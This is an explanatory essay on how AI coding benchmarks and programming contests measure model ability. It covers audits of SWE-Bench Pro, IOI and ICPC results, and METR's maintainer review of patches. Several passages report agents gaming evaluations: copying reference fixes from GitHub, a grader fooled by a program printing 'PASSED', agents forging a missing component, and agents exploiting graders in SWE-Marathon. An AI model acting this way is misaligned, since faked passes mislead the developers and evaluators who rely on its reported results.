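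The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to deter companies from training on the code. They left out fixes of ten lines or fewer, and the average reference patch changes 107 lines in about four files. To avoid cases like pylint-4551, they added written requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests call.

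GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of those from private startup code. The private code may have been harder or less familiar to the model, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

Other organisations adopted the public set, including the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it added the set to its dashboard of AI progress because developers were moving away from Verified. OpenAI reports that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Deng and colleagues' own table has a best score of 43.6%, well above that starting figure, so a change in test conditions may explain part of the rise. Tech Jack Solutions attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had tested in its own harness.

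In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

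Both reviews found tests that were too strict, tests too weak to catch incomplete work, and prompts that omitted requirements or were misleading. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so nobody knows how often they would have called a sound task broken. Some of the 445 unflagged tasks may also be broken.

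### More passes than sound tasks

If the agent review is right, 531 tasks, or 72.6% of the benchmark, were sound. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, 109 passes were on broken ones. If the engineers' count is right, only 482 tasks were sound, and at least 105 passes were on broken ones.

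Weak tests let incomplete fixes pass, but they are too rare to explain all of the model's passes on faulty tasks. The agent review found weak tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. Even if the model passed all 30, it must have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults. By the engineers' figures, weak tests affect about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes unexplained.

Some of these were probably good guesses, since a model can pass a test that accepts only one of several valid choices by making the same choice as the developer. Others may have come from memory, although OpenAI's interrogation had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model had produced a complete reference patch.

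An agent with internet access can also look up the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that an unnamed leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. They also found instructions that gave away the solution, including one that specified the function and the block of code to change. Some tasks that the auditors called broken may be fine.

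OpenAI also had a reason to find fault with these benchmarks. Its models compete on them, and Anthropic held the top score on both shortly before each audit. On Pro, Tech Jack Solutions lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, more than 20 points behind Claude Fable 5, although that figure comes from Anthropic. But OpenAI had built Verified and recommended Pro, so with both audits it was also admitting that it had been wrong.

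Anyone can check the faults in pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 by comparing the issue with the tests. The total for Pro is harder to verify. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, excluded a Pro task only if an auditor had released evidence about that task. It removed 112 tasks because of a public audit by a researcher named Kim and one more because of OpenAI's audit.

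### Audits by other researchers

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) of Purdue University checked every task in both benchmarks for overly strict tests. They asked whether every reasonable fix a competent developer might write from the description would pass. Two models from rival companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rated each task from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted a task as too strict only if both models rated it at least 3.

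Aggarwal and Hu tested this method on tasks that earlier evidence had classified. The two models flagged 100 of 112 tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 sound ones. These were fairly clear cases, so the method is probably less accurate on borderline tasks. The method flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%).

One flagged task concerns a Django date selector that crashed when someone entered an extremely large year, month or day. The only requirement in the issue is that it stop crashing, but the hidden test requires it to return the text "0-0-0". A patch that returned the invalid date as entered would fail, even though the selector already handled other invalid dates that way.

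The top 30 submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks may simply have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and then reran 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Some of those patches were probably wrong, because looser tests let more wrong code through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would raise the top submissions' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

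Verified's tests also make the opposite error of accepting incorrect patches. Aggarwal and Hu describe a project, SWE-ABS, that strengthened the tests. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank. The two kinds of error partly cancel in a total score, as in the earlier example of a faulty grader, but they need not cancel equally for every model.

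Scale AI repaired its benchmark in October 2026, together with the AI developer Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours examining the suspected faults. When they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text and pass the hidden tests. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Those 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, far more than OpenAI's 30%, but 223 of the repairs changed only files used for grading, such as scripts that had run far more tests than necessary.

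One corrected task involves a program that lists the applications on a Mac. Agents were instructed to use the name of an application's folder when the program can't read the application's name, so some returned "Sample.app", but the correct answer in the test was "Sample". No earlier configuration had solved the task, but all five systems the engineers tried solved it after the engineers added a sentence about removing ".app".

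Dan and colleagues also changed the grading process. The old grader ran in the same environment as the agent, and they showed with a scripted agent that replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" earned full marks. Real agents were less blatant, but some forged a missing software component when they could not download it. The new process blocks internet access and tests each patch in a fresh copy of the environment.

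Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, all but four. The weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Flaws in the benchmark therefore probably caused many of the failures on the old version. But the repaired tasks are still public and older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't prevent a model from reproducing a memorized fix.

### What developers use instead

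By the second half of 2026, AI companies were promoting their models with other benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* cites Frontier-Bench and CursorBench. CursorBench comes from Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. OpenAI cited DeepSWE v1.1 when it launched GPT-6.1 Sol in September, according to Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.1 Sol shows dramatic improvements in legacy code migration including COBOL* (2026).

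Both companies have also used FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Anthropic cited it when launching Claude Fable 5, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the newest version in November.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes criteria for whether a patch is good enough to merge, based on a method Cognition developed with open-source maintainers. A patch earns points for each criterion it meets, but gets zero if it fails an essential one. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an average score of 45.5%, which is not the share of tasks it solved. It scored 54.6% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and lower standards.

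Some new benchmarks focus on longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), whose contact author works at Abundant AI, has 20 tasks, and leading agents solve fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, the agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader instead of doing the work.

Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data made by human experts, runs APEX-SWE, a benchmark whose tasks include building and connecting systems. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 65.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, each with a margin of error of about six points. That 20-point gap is much easier to trust than a three-point lead on Verified.

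Private code reduces the risk of contamination, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* introduces SnowPR, a set of 65 code changes by the data company's own engineers. One version of Snowflake's own coding agent, Cortex Code, solved the most tasks, 62 of 65, when any success in three attempts counted. Like SWE-bench, SnowPR grades with the tests that came with each change, although Snowflake first put its tasks through automatic checks and an adversarial review.

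Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from code the company licensed from other businesses. The tasks include billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems. The best result was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The same model and harness solved 99.1% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Ten tasks are too few for a precise score. The gap could come from harder work, unfamiliar code or faults in the new tests, which have not yet had the scrutiny that Verified and Pro received.

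## Programming contests and ratings as evidence that AI beats people

Programming contests allow a direct comparison between AI and people, whereas people rarely attempt the tasks in repair benchmarks under the same conditions as AI. In a contest, many people work on the same problems within the same time limit, and one grader scores them all. The problems are new, so no model can have memorized them. In 2024 an OpenAI system finished in the middle of the field at the world's main contest for school students. By August 2026 AI systems had outscored the best human contestants at that contest and at another leading one.

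### What contestants have to do

A contest problem specifies a small program exactly and limits its running time and memory. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Japanese contest site AtCoder. The program receives two strings of zeros and ones, S and T, and must find the smallest number of digits to change in T so that T appears somewhere inside S. If S is 0001 and T is 101, the answer is 1, because changing the first digit of T gives 001.

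The obvious method is to compare T with S at every possible position. But S can be a million digits long, so this could take 250 billion comparisons, and the time limit is three seconds. The contestant has to recognise that the counting is a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform can compute in tens of millions of steps. The code is short for someone who knows the method, so the difficulty is in seeing that it applies.

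Two contests appear in most claims about AI. One is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students compete alone. On each of two days, they have five hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with different limits, so a correct but slow program earns some of the points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. About one in twelve contestants wins gold.

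In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. A problem counts as solved only if a program passes every test. The team that solves the most problems wins. Time breaks ties, with a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission to a problem that the team later solves.

### From contest results to a rating

Codeforces, a website that hosts frequent contests, gives each competitor a rating similar to the Elo rating in chess. If competitor A has rating Ra and competitor B has rating Rb, the chance that A ranks above B is:

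P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two competitors with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports two estimated ratings for o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's o1 model with extra training for contests. The model was rated 1,807 on its own and 2,214 with added software that chose which of its many solutions to submit. For this pair, the exponent is (1,807 − 2,214)/400, or about −1.02, and 10^−1.02 is about 0.096, so P is 1/1.096, or 0.91. The model with the selection software should finish ahead of the same model without it in 91% of contests.

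(The paper prints the formula without the "1 +". This is presumably a slip, since that version would make each of two equal competitors certain to beat the other.)

The paper's best-known figure is the rating of 2,724 for an early version of o3, a later OpenAI model. OpenAI simulated the model's participation in 12 past contests rather than entering it in live ones. The contests ran from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the model's training data. For each problem, o3 generated 1,162 solutions and ranked them with a scoring function it had learned. OpenAI submitted up to ten of the top-ranked solutions and counted the problem as solved if any passed the full tests. It then calculated where o3's total score would have placed it in each contest and found the rating that made those placings most likely.

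Ten submissions had been the convention since 2022, when DeepMind published AlphaCode, a contest system that picked its ten from up to a million candidates. The selection matters a great deal. On one problem, only 6 of o3's 1,162 solutions were correct, so ten chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the first solution OpenAI submitted from the ranking passed.

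OpenAI put the rating at the 99.8th percentile and estimated that o3 would be among the top 200 active competitors. The percentile compares o3 with people who compete on Codeforces, not with programmers in general. OpenAI also noted that the very best competitors were still much stronger and solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

### Speed and the difficulty of the problems solved

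OpenAI had announced almost the same rating, 2,727, in December 2024 without explaining the method. The Codeforces user raoxj (2024) objected in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* that a model could reach that rating without solving any problem of that difficulty.

Codeforces rates problems as well as people. A problem's rating is the rating of a contestant who has a 50% chance of solving it. The points for a problem fall over time, to about half by the end of a three-hour contest. People usually reach the problems at their own level late and get fewer points for them. A model that solves easier problems in the first minute gets nearly full points for them.

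raoxj calculated what such a model would need in eight recent contests. In one of them, a score worth about 2,727 required only the first two problems and an 83% chance of solving the third, which had a rating of 2,100. In the three contests restricted to stronger competitors, the hardest problem needed was between 2,100 and 2,400. raoxj still called that extremely impressive.

Two months later, OpenAI published a method that removed most of this advantage. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI ignored the model's speed and gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI says using o3's real speed would have produced a higher rating.

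The paper's list of individual problems is a more direct check. o3 solved 8 of the 11 problems rated from 2,700 to 2,900 and 3 of the 24 rated 3,000 or more. These results are roughly what a rating of 2,724 should mean, so although the objection is right that ratings based on speed are flawed, that flaw does not explain o3's rating.

The simulation still gave o3 one advantage. People see only the results of preliminary tests during a Codeforces contest, whereas o3 could try again after failing the full tests. OpenAI considers this advantage small because the preliminary tests are usually strong and o3 rarely needed many attempts.

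### One attempt at the hardest problems

In June 2025, four months after OpenAI's paper, Zheng and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Their team, which included olympiad medallists, built LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. They collected the problems as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its rating of 2,116 put it in the top 1.5% of contestants.

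The main difference was in the conditions. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it could not run its code before submitting it. "Hard" problems were those rated above 3,000, a level Zheng and colleagues say is beyond more than 99.9% of competitors. A model that scores zero on these problems is behind a few top competitors, but not necessarily behind ordinary contestants.

OpenAI's data are consistent with the zero. In its simulation, only about 1% of o3's individual solutions to the 22 problems rated above 3,000 were correct. The model solved three of the 22 because it had many attempts and a good way of choosing among them, the same effect that makes pass@100 higher than pass@1.

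Zheng and colleagues also found that models did well on problems where a known technique or a long systematic derivation was enough, and badly where the solution depended on noticing something. In one game problem, two players take turns painting cells in a row of up to half a million. The solver has to notice that the relevant values repeat every 34 cells, and can then write the program in fewer than twenty lines. Most models had ratings below 1,500 on problems of this type. Compared with people of similar rating, o3-mini made more mistakes in the idea behind a solution and fewer in writing the code.

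These scores are old. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, tested newer models on LiveCodeBench Pro, also with one attempt per problem. GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 78.2%. They give only an overall score for each model, so the results show large progress but not how many hard problems the models solved.

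*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, October 2025) illustrates how much a percentile depends on the people in the comparison. It tested 34 models on 403 problems from 14 informatics olympiads, with an average of 60 official tests per problem. GPT-5 reached the 81.76th percentile of the human olympiad contestants, far below the 99.8th percentile that the older o3 reached on Codeforces. Anyone can compete on Codeforces, and its problems and scoring also differ from those of the olympiads.

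### Live matches from 2024 to 2026

Testers who simulate a contest can choose which contests to use and what rules apply. In a live match, the organisers choose the problems, and no competitor has seen them beforehand.

OpenAI's o1-ioi competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The IOI committee allowed the entry, and a member of its technical committee hosted a portal for the system's submissions. The system had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit 50 programs for each, chosen from thousands of candidates. It scored 213 points out of 600, which placed it in the 49th percentile.

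In 2025 an OpenAI system competed in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. Contestants in this division try to get the highest score on a problem for which a perfect answer is impractical to find. The system worked for ten hours without human help and led for most of that time, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, overtook it and won. The system finished second, ahead of the other 11 people. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the other division, which requires exact solutions to mathematical problems.

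At IOI 2025, OpenAI competed in an online track for AI systems with the same time limit and 50-submission limit as the students. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI scored at gold-medal level and, according to one of its researchers, ranked sixth against 330 human contestants. OpenAI had trained o1-ioi specifically for an earlier IOI, but in 2025 it combined several general-purpose models.

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. The fourth-placed human team won gold with nine. OpenAI told The Decoder (2025) that its system received the same problem documents as the students, had the same five hours, and submitted its programs to an official ICPC judge. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last, which no human team had managed, on its ninth submission.

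The organisers' role at that event is less clear than the scores. TechSpot states that neither company officially entered and attributes the results to "internal tests", which conflicts with OpenAI's account that the official judge graded its programs. Both systems could have been outside the official ranking even if an ICPC judge graded their programs. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the company's models could compile and run code but had no internet access. SQ Magazine (2025) reports that Gemini used several agents that also ran code and revised their solutions.

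OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals in July 2026 and won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to favour people, but Dębiak told Understanding AI that he guessed the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. He stressed that this was hard to estimate.

In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the seven-hour contest, including two that none of the 12 finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes a less one-sided contest than the final score suggests. After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at the two problems that observers considered hardest, and it needed about three hours to solve the first of them. OpenAI's team had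 expected it to solve everything because it usually finished earlier contests in under an hour.

This was an exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored. The organisers offered 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI. At the closing ceremony they gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, which publicly recognised the result but did not give the AI a place in the human ranking. The system had no internet access. A researcher at OpenAI described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power during the contest.

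IOI 2026 took place in Tashkent in August. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points in a field of nearly 400 contestants, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues report that their system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra model, scored 535.4 on the same problems during the competition. A gold medal required 361.12 points. They believe it is the first AI system to outscore the top human on an IOI problem set.

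The team kept to the contestants' time limits, used the same submission platform, and gave the system no internet access and at most 50 submissions per problem. But the system was not an official contestant and nobody from the IOI supervised the run, so this result rests on the team's own account. Luck may also have affected the margin. Ficek and colleagues later ran a simpler version of the system five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.7, but the lowest run scored 495.0, just below Xu's score.

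The next ICPC World Finals were due in Dubai on 15–20 November 2026, according to Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, which lists OpenAI and Google among the contest's long-term sponsors. Both companies also use ICPC results to promote their models. Their sponsorship does not change the tests, but it is a reason for the organisers to publish the AI scores themselves.

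### Equal limits and unequal resources

The AI systems had the same time and submission limits as people but not the same resources, although their teams usually say the conditions were the same. At IOI 2026, each student worked alone, while NVIDIA's system used up to 760 of the company's GB300 processors at once. Over ten hours of competition, it could have used as much as 7,600 processor-hours.

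The system wrote far more programs than it submitted. For each problem it generated 200 candidates, grouped similar ones together, and submitted ten that represented different approaches. It then used the subtask scores to guide the next 200. After four rounds it generated another 1,000, ran them on test inputs it had written itself, and submitted the ten that ranked highest. A student who wrote 50 programs for one problem would have almost no time left for the others.

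Extra attempts can raise a model's score from ordinary to gold-medal level. The table compares scores, out of 600 points, for the same model on the same IOI problems. Ficek and colleagues trained Nano-CC, a small model, and Ultra-CC, a large one, for programming contests.

| Model and contest | Fewer attempts | More attempts | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 213 (50 submissions) | 362 (10,000 submissions) | about 360 |
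| Nano-CC, IOI 2025 | 291 (1 attempt) | 468 (50 submissions) | 438 |
| Ultra-CC, IOI 2025 | 304 (1 attempt) | 502 (50 submissions) | 438 |

Reports of gold medals should state how many attempts the model was given. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports gold-medal performance by a notably small model on the 2025 problems of both the IOI and the ICPC. When Ficek and colleagues gave the same model one attempt at each problem, it earned 37% of the IOI points and solved 42% of the ICPC problems, or about five of the 12.

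Asking a released model for a solution once is closer to the single-attempt condition. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three IOI tasks, with one attempt per prompt and reasoning time set to medium. The model had an advantage over the human contestants on only one task. This comparison instead unfairly favored the contestants, who had five hours and 50 submissions per task. Vals AI, which tests released models on IOI problems, lists Grok 4.5 in 35th place with 40.6% of the points. A gold medal required between 60% and 73% of the points in the contests of 2024 to 2026.

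Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources were unequal and call their result a comparison of systems. They also disclose more than OpenAI has. The published accounts of OpenAI's matches in 2025 and 2026 include no figures for its processors, the number of candidate programs or the cost. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a win came mainly from a better model or from more computing power.

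The number of processors is irrelevant to the claim that a machine can now solve problems that the best people cannot solve in the time available. It matters a great deal if the claim is that AI is a cheaper programmer, or that the model anyone can buy would have won.

### From contest to profession

Contests measure what they set out to measure better than most benchmarks do, because their problems are new and their tests are unusually strong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *AetherCode* how hard those tests are to reproduce. They collected 456 contest problems and over 30,000 human solutions, some correct and some wrong. Their automatic system wrote tests that rejected 89.9% of the wrong solutions, and 67 experienced competitors had to write more tests to reject the rest. A benchmark that copies contest problems but generates its own tests may therefore overrate the models. Official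 contest judges usually don't have this problem.

Wang and colleagues also argued that a large gap remained between AI and the best human competitors. That conclusion no longer holds for the strongest systems. Understanding AI concluded that the 2026 AtCoder finals were probably the last at which people had a realistic chance of beating top AI models. That seems right, because the organisers ran the match, the opponents were among the best in the world, and the system won both divisions by a wide margin. The IOI result supports the same conclusion but would not be enough alone, because nobody supervised it.

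Understanding AI also wrote that human programmers were not obsolete, at least not yet. This is consistent with AI's contest results, because contest organisers do much of a programmer's work in advance. They decide which problem is worth solving, remove ambiguities from its description and write tests that identify a correct answer. Jaana Dogan's team at Google had spent most of a year choosing between possible designs.

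Contest programs are also small and written from scratch. Contestants do not have to understand a large existing system, and nobody has to maintain their code afterward. Wang and colleagues point out that Codeforces contests, which have five to seven problems in two or three hours, leave little room even for problems that need a long program. By contrast, the tasks in *LoLBench* involve very large systems, and even the best agent failed most of them.

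Contest results are some evidence about ability in other kinds of programming. From o1 to o3, the estimated Codeforces rating of OpenAI's models rose from 1,673 to 2,724, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks they solved rose by 22.8 percentage points. SWE-bench Verified has serious faults, but these gains suggest that some of what made o3 better at contests also helped it repair real software.

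Contest results are weaker evidence of general programming ability when developers train a model specifically for contests. Ficek and colleagues trained Nano-CC on contest problems and more than doubled its single-attempt score on IOI 2025, from 130 points to 291. They warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming. OpenAI says it did not train its systems for the individual contests in 2025 and 2026. If so, its wins are better evidence of general programming ability than NVIDIA's higher-than-human score at the IOI, even though NVIDIA's team published much more about its method.

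## Whether maintainers and users would accept the AI's changes

A contestant's work is done once a program passes the judge's tests, but in a working project someone also has to decide whether to keep the code, and may object to things no test checks. METR asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Researchers at Alibaba later checked whether agents had done everything users asked for.

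### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

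The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 that had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only for a side check. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests.

Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issue was open. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. The projects' usual automatic checks would not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had already passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, since a good patch normally includes tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

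The blinding was imperfect. A maintainer could recognise a human patch because it was already part of the project, or guess from a patch's style that a model had written it. Maintainers also saw the same issue several times with different patches, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

### The human patches as a control

Maintainers disagree with one another, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the patch. To measure this, METR had them review 47 of the original human patches, chosen at random. They accepted 68%, although their projects had merged all of them years earlier. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable.

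METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. In METR's hypothetical example, maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, so the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The division assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of the patches that deserve merging and never accept one that doesn't. If they also accept some bad patches, the adjusted score is too high.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. The adjusted gap can be roughly checked from the counts of passing patches. Five models attempted 95 tasks each, and 265 of the 475 attempts passed the tests, or 56%. Subtracting 34.9 points leaves about 21% that the maintainers accepted. Dividing 21% by 0.68 to make the adjustment gives 31%, about 25 points below the test score.

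METR's summary that maintainers would reject "roughly half" of the passing AI patches is relative to the acceptance rate for human patches. Maintainers accepted about 37% of the passing AI patches and 68% of the human ones, and 37% is a little over half of 68%.

METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on 47 patches. Sampling error would put the true figure between about 55% and 81%, and the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points, so the gap is real for these reviewers. How far it applies to others is less certain, because it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project has higher standards or only that maintainer does.

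### Why maintainers said no

Some passing patches did not resolve the issue or had other bugs. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such basic errors. Other patches fixed the issue but broke something else. Both kinds are false passes in the usual sense, and better tests could have caught them. Maintainers rejected others for code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Such code may work well, and more tests would not expose the problem.

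The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 tasks, up from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many that would previously have failed the tests now fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, on 61 tasks against 63, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

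Fussiness about details does not explain the gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. The models' scores under this standard were still only about half of their test scores.

### Weaker findings about progress

METR also asked whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose faster than the maintainers' scores by 9.6 percentage points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference could be due to chance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster. The study therefore doesn't establish whether agents are improving faster at passing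 tests than at satisfying maintainers.

In another analysis, METR expressed the gap as a time horizon, meaning the time a person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Neither number is precise, because most tasks in the benchmark are short and METR had to extrapolate. METR is confident only that the tests give a much longer horizon.

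### One attempt, and older models

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The result is a reason not to read a score of 60% as meaning that an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided. METR adds that the gap makes its earlier trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, slightly less surprising.

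The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The Decoder pointed out that much of the enthusiasm for coding agents at the time concerned later models, such as Claude Opus 4.5. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argued on X that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would close quickly. He may be right, but his argument assumes that the qualities maintainers care about improve as fast as AI's other capabilities, and METR's trend analysis could not establish whether they do.

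FrontierCode tests newer models in a related way, using criteria that maintainers wrote in advance instead of having them judge each patch. On version 2.0, Cognition reports 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, close behind Claude Opus 5.5. These scores are points, so they can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates. Claude Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon by about seven points on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, but leads them by 17 and 19 points on version 2.0, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines. A more demanding standard can therefore reveal large differences between models that had looked similar. However, Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in benchmarks that suggest AI coding still needs improvement.

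### One issue in 27, or 75 tasks in 138

METR's side check seems to contradict OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark. Among 27 issues where a patch had failed the tests, METR's maintainers found only one (3.7%) where the patch was valid. OpenAI's engineers found that 75 of 138 tasks (54%) had tests that were too strict or that checked behaviour missing from the description.

OpenAI and METR used very different samples. OpenAI audited 75 tasks, 15% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had repeatedly failed, which is where unfair tests should be most common. METR's sample wasn't random either. Its 27 issues came from three projects and from 31 patches that maintainers happened to review during a pilot and a later check. OpenAI gave examples of unfair tests from pylint and SymPy, which METR did not cover.

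OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted a task as faulty if its tests could reject a valid solution, while METR counted a false rejection only if the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. Suppose an agent gives its function a name that the hidden tests don't expect, and the function also draws the wrong diagram. OpenAI would count the task as faulty, but METR would not count a false rejection, because a maintainer would reject the patch for the wrong diagram.

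A rough calculation shows how far this reconciles the figures. If 15% of METR's 27 issues had unfair tests, about four were affected. If half of the failed patches on those four were otherwise sound, and maintainers accepted sound patches 68% of the time, METR should have found one or two failed patches that maintainers accepted. It found one. METR's figure may still be too low, because the one-half is a guess and unfair tests should be more common than 15% among tasks with failed patches. But with only 27 issues, finding one would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, even if METR had picked the issues at random.

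METR partly justified its assumption about failed patches by citing OpenAI's original screening of the benchmark. According to Zeng and colleagues, developers in that screening flagged 61.1% of sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, but the later audit shows that they missed many other such tasks.

This error could make METR's gap too large, but probably doesn't explain all of it. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of the failed patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 13. For the gap to disappear, they would have had to accept about 39% of the failed patches, slightly more than the share of passing patches they did accept. Both teams are probably right, with the tests rejecting some good patches and passing many that maintainers would not accept.

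### What users asked for

Maintainers judge whether a change belongs in their project, while a user who asks an agent to alter an app mostly wants to know whether the agent did what they asked. In October 2026, researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities published a benchmark of such user requests. The press calls it CoDesignBench or Co-Design Bench.

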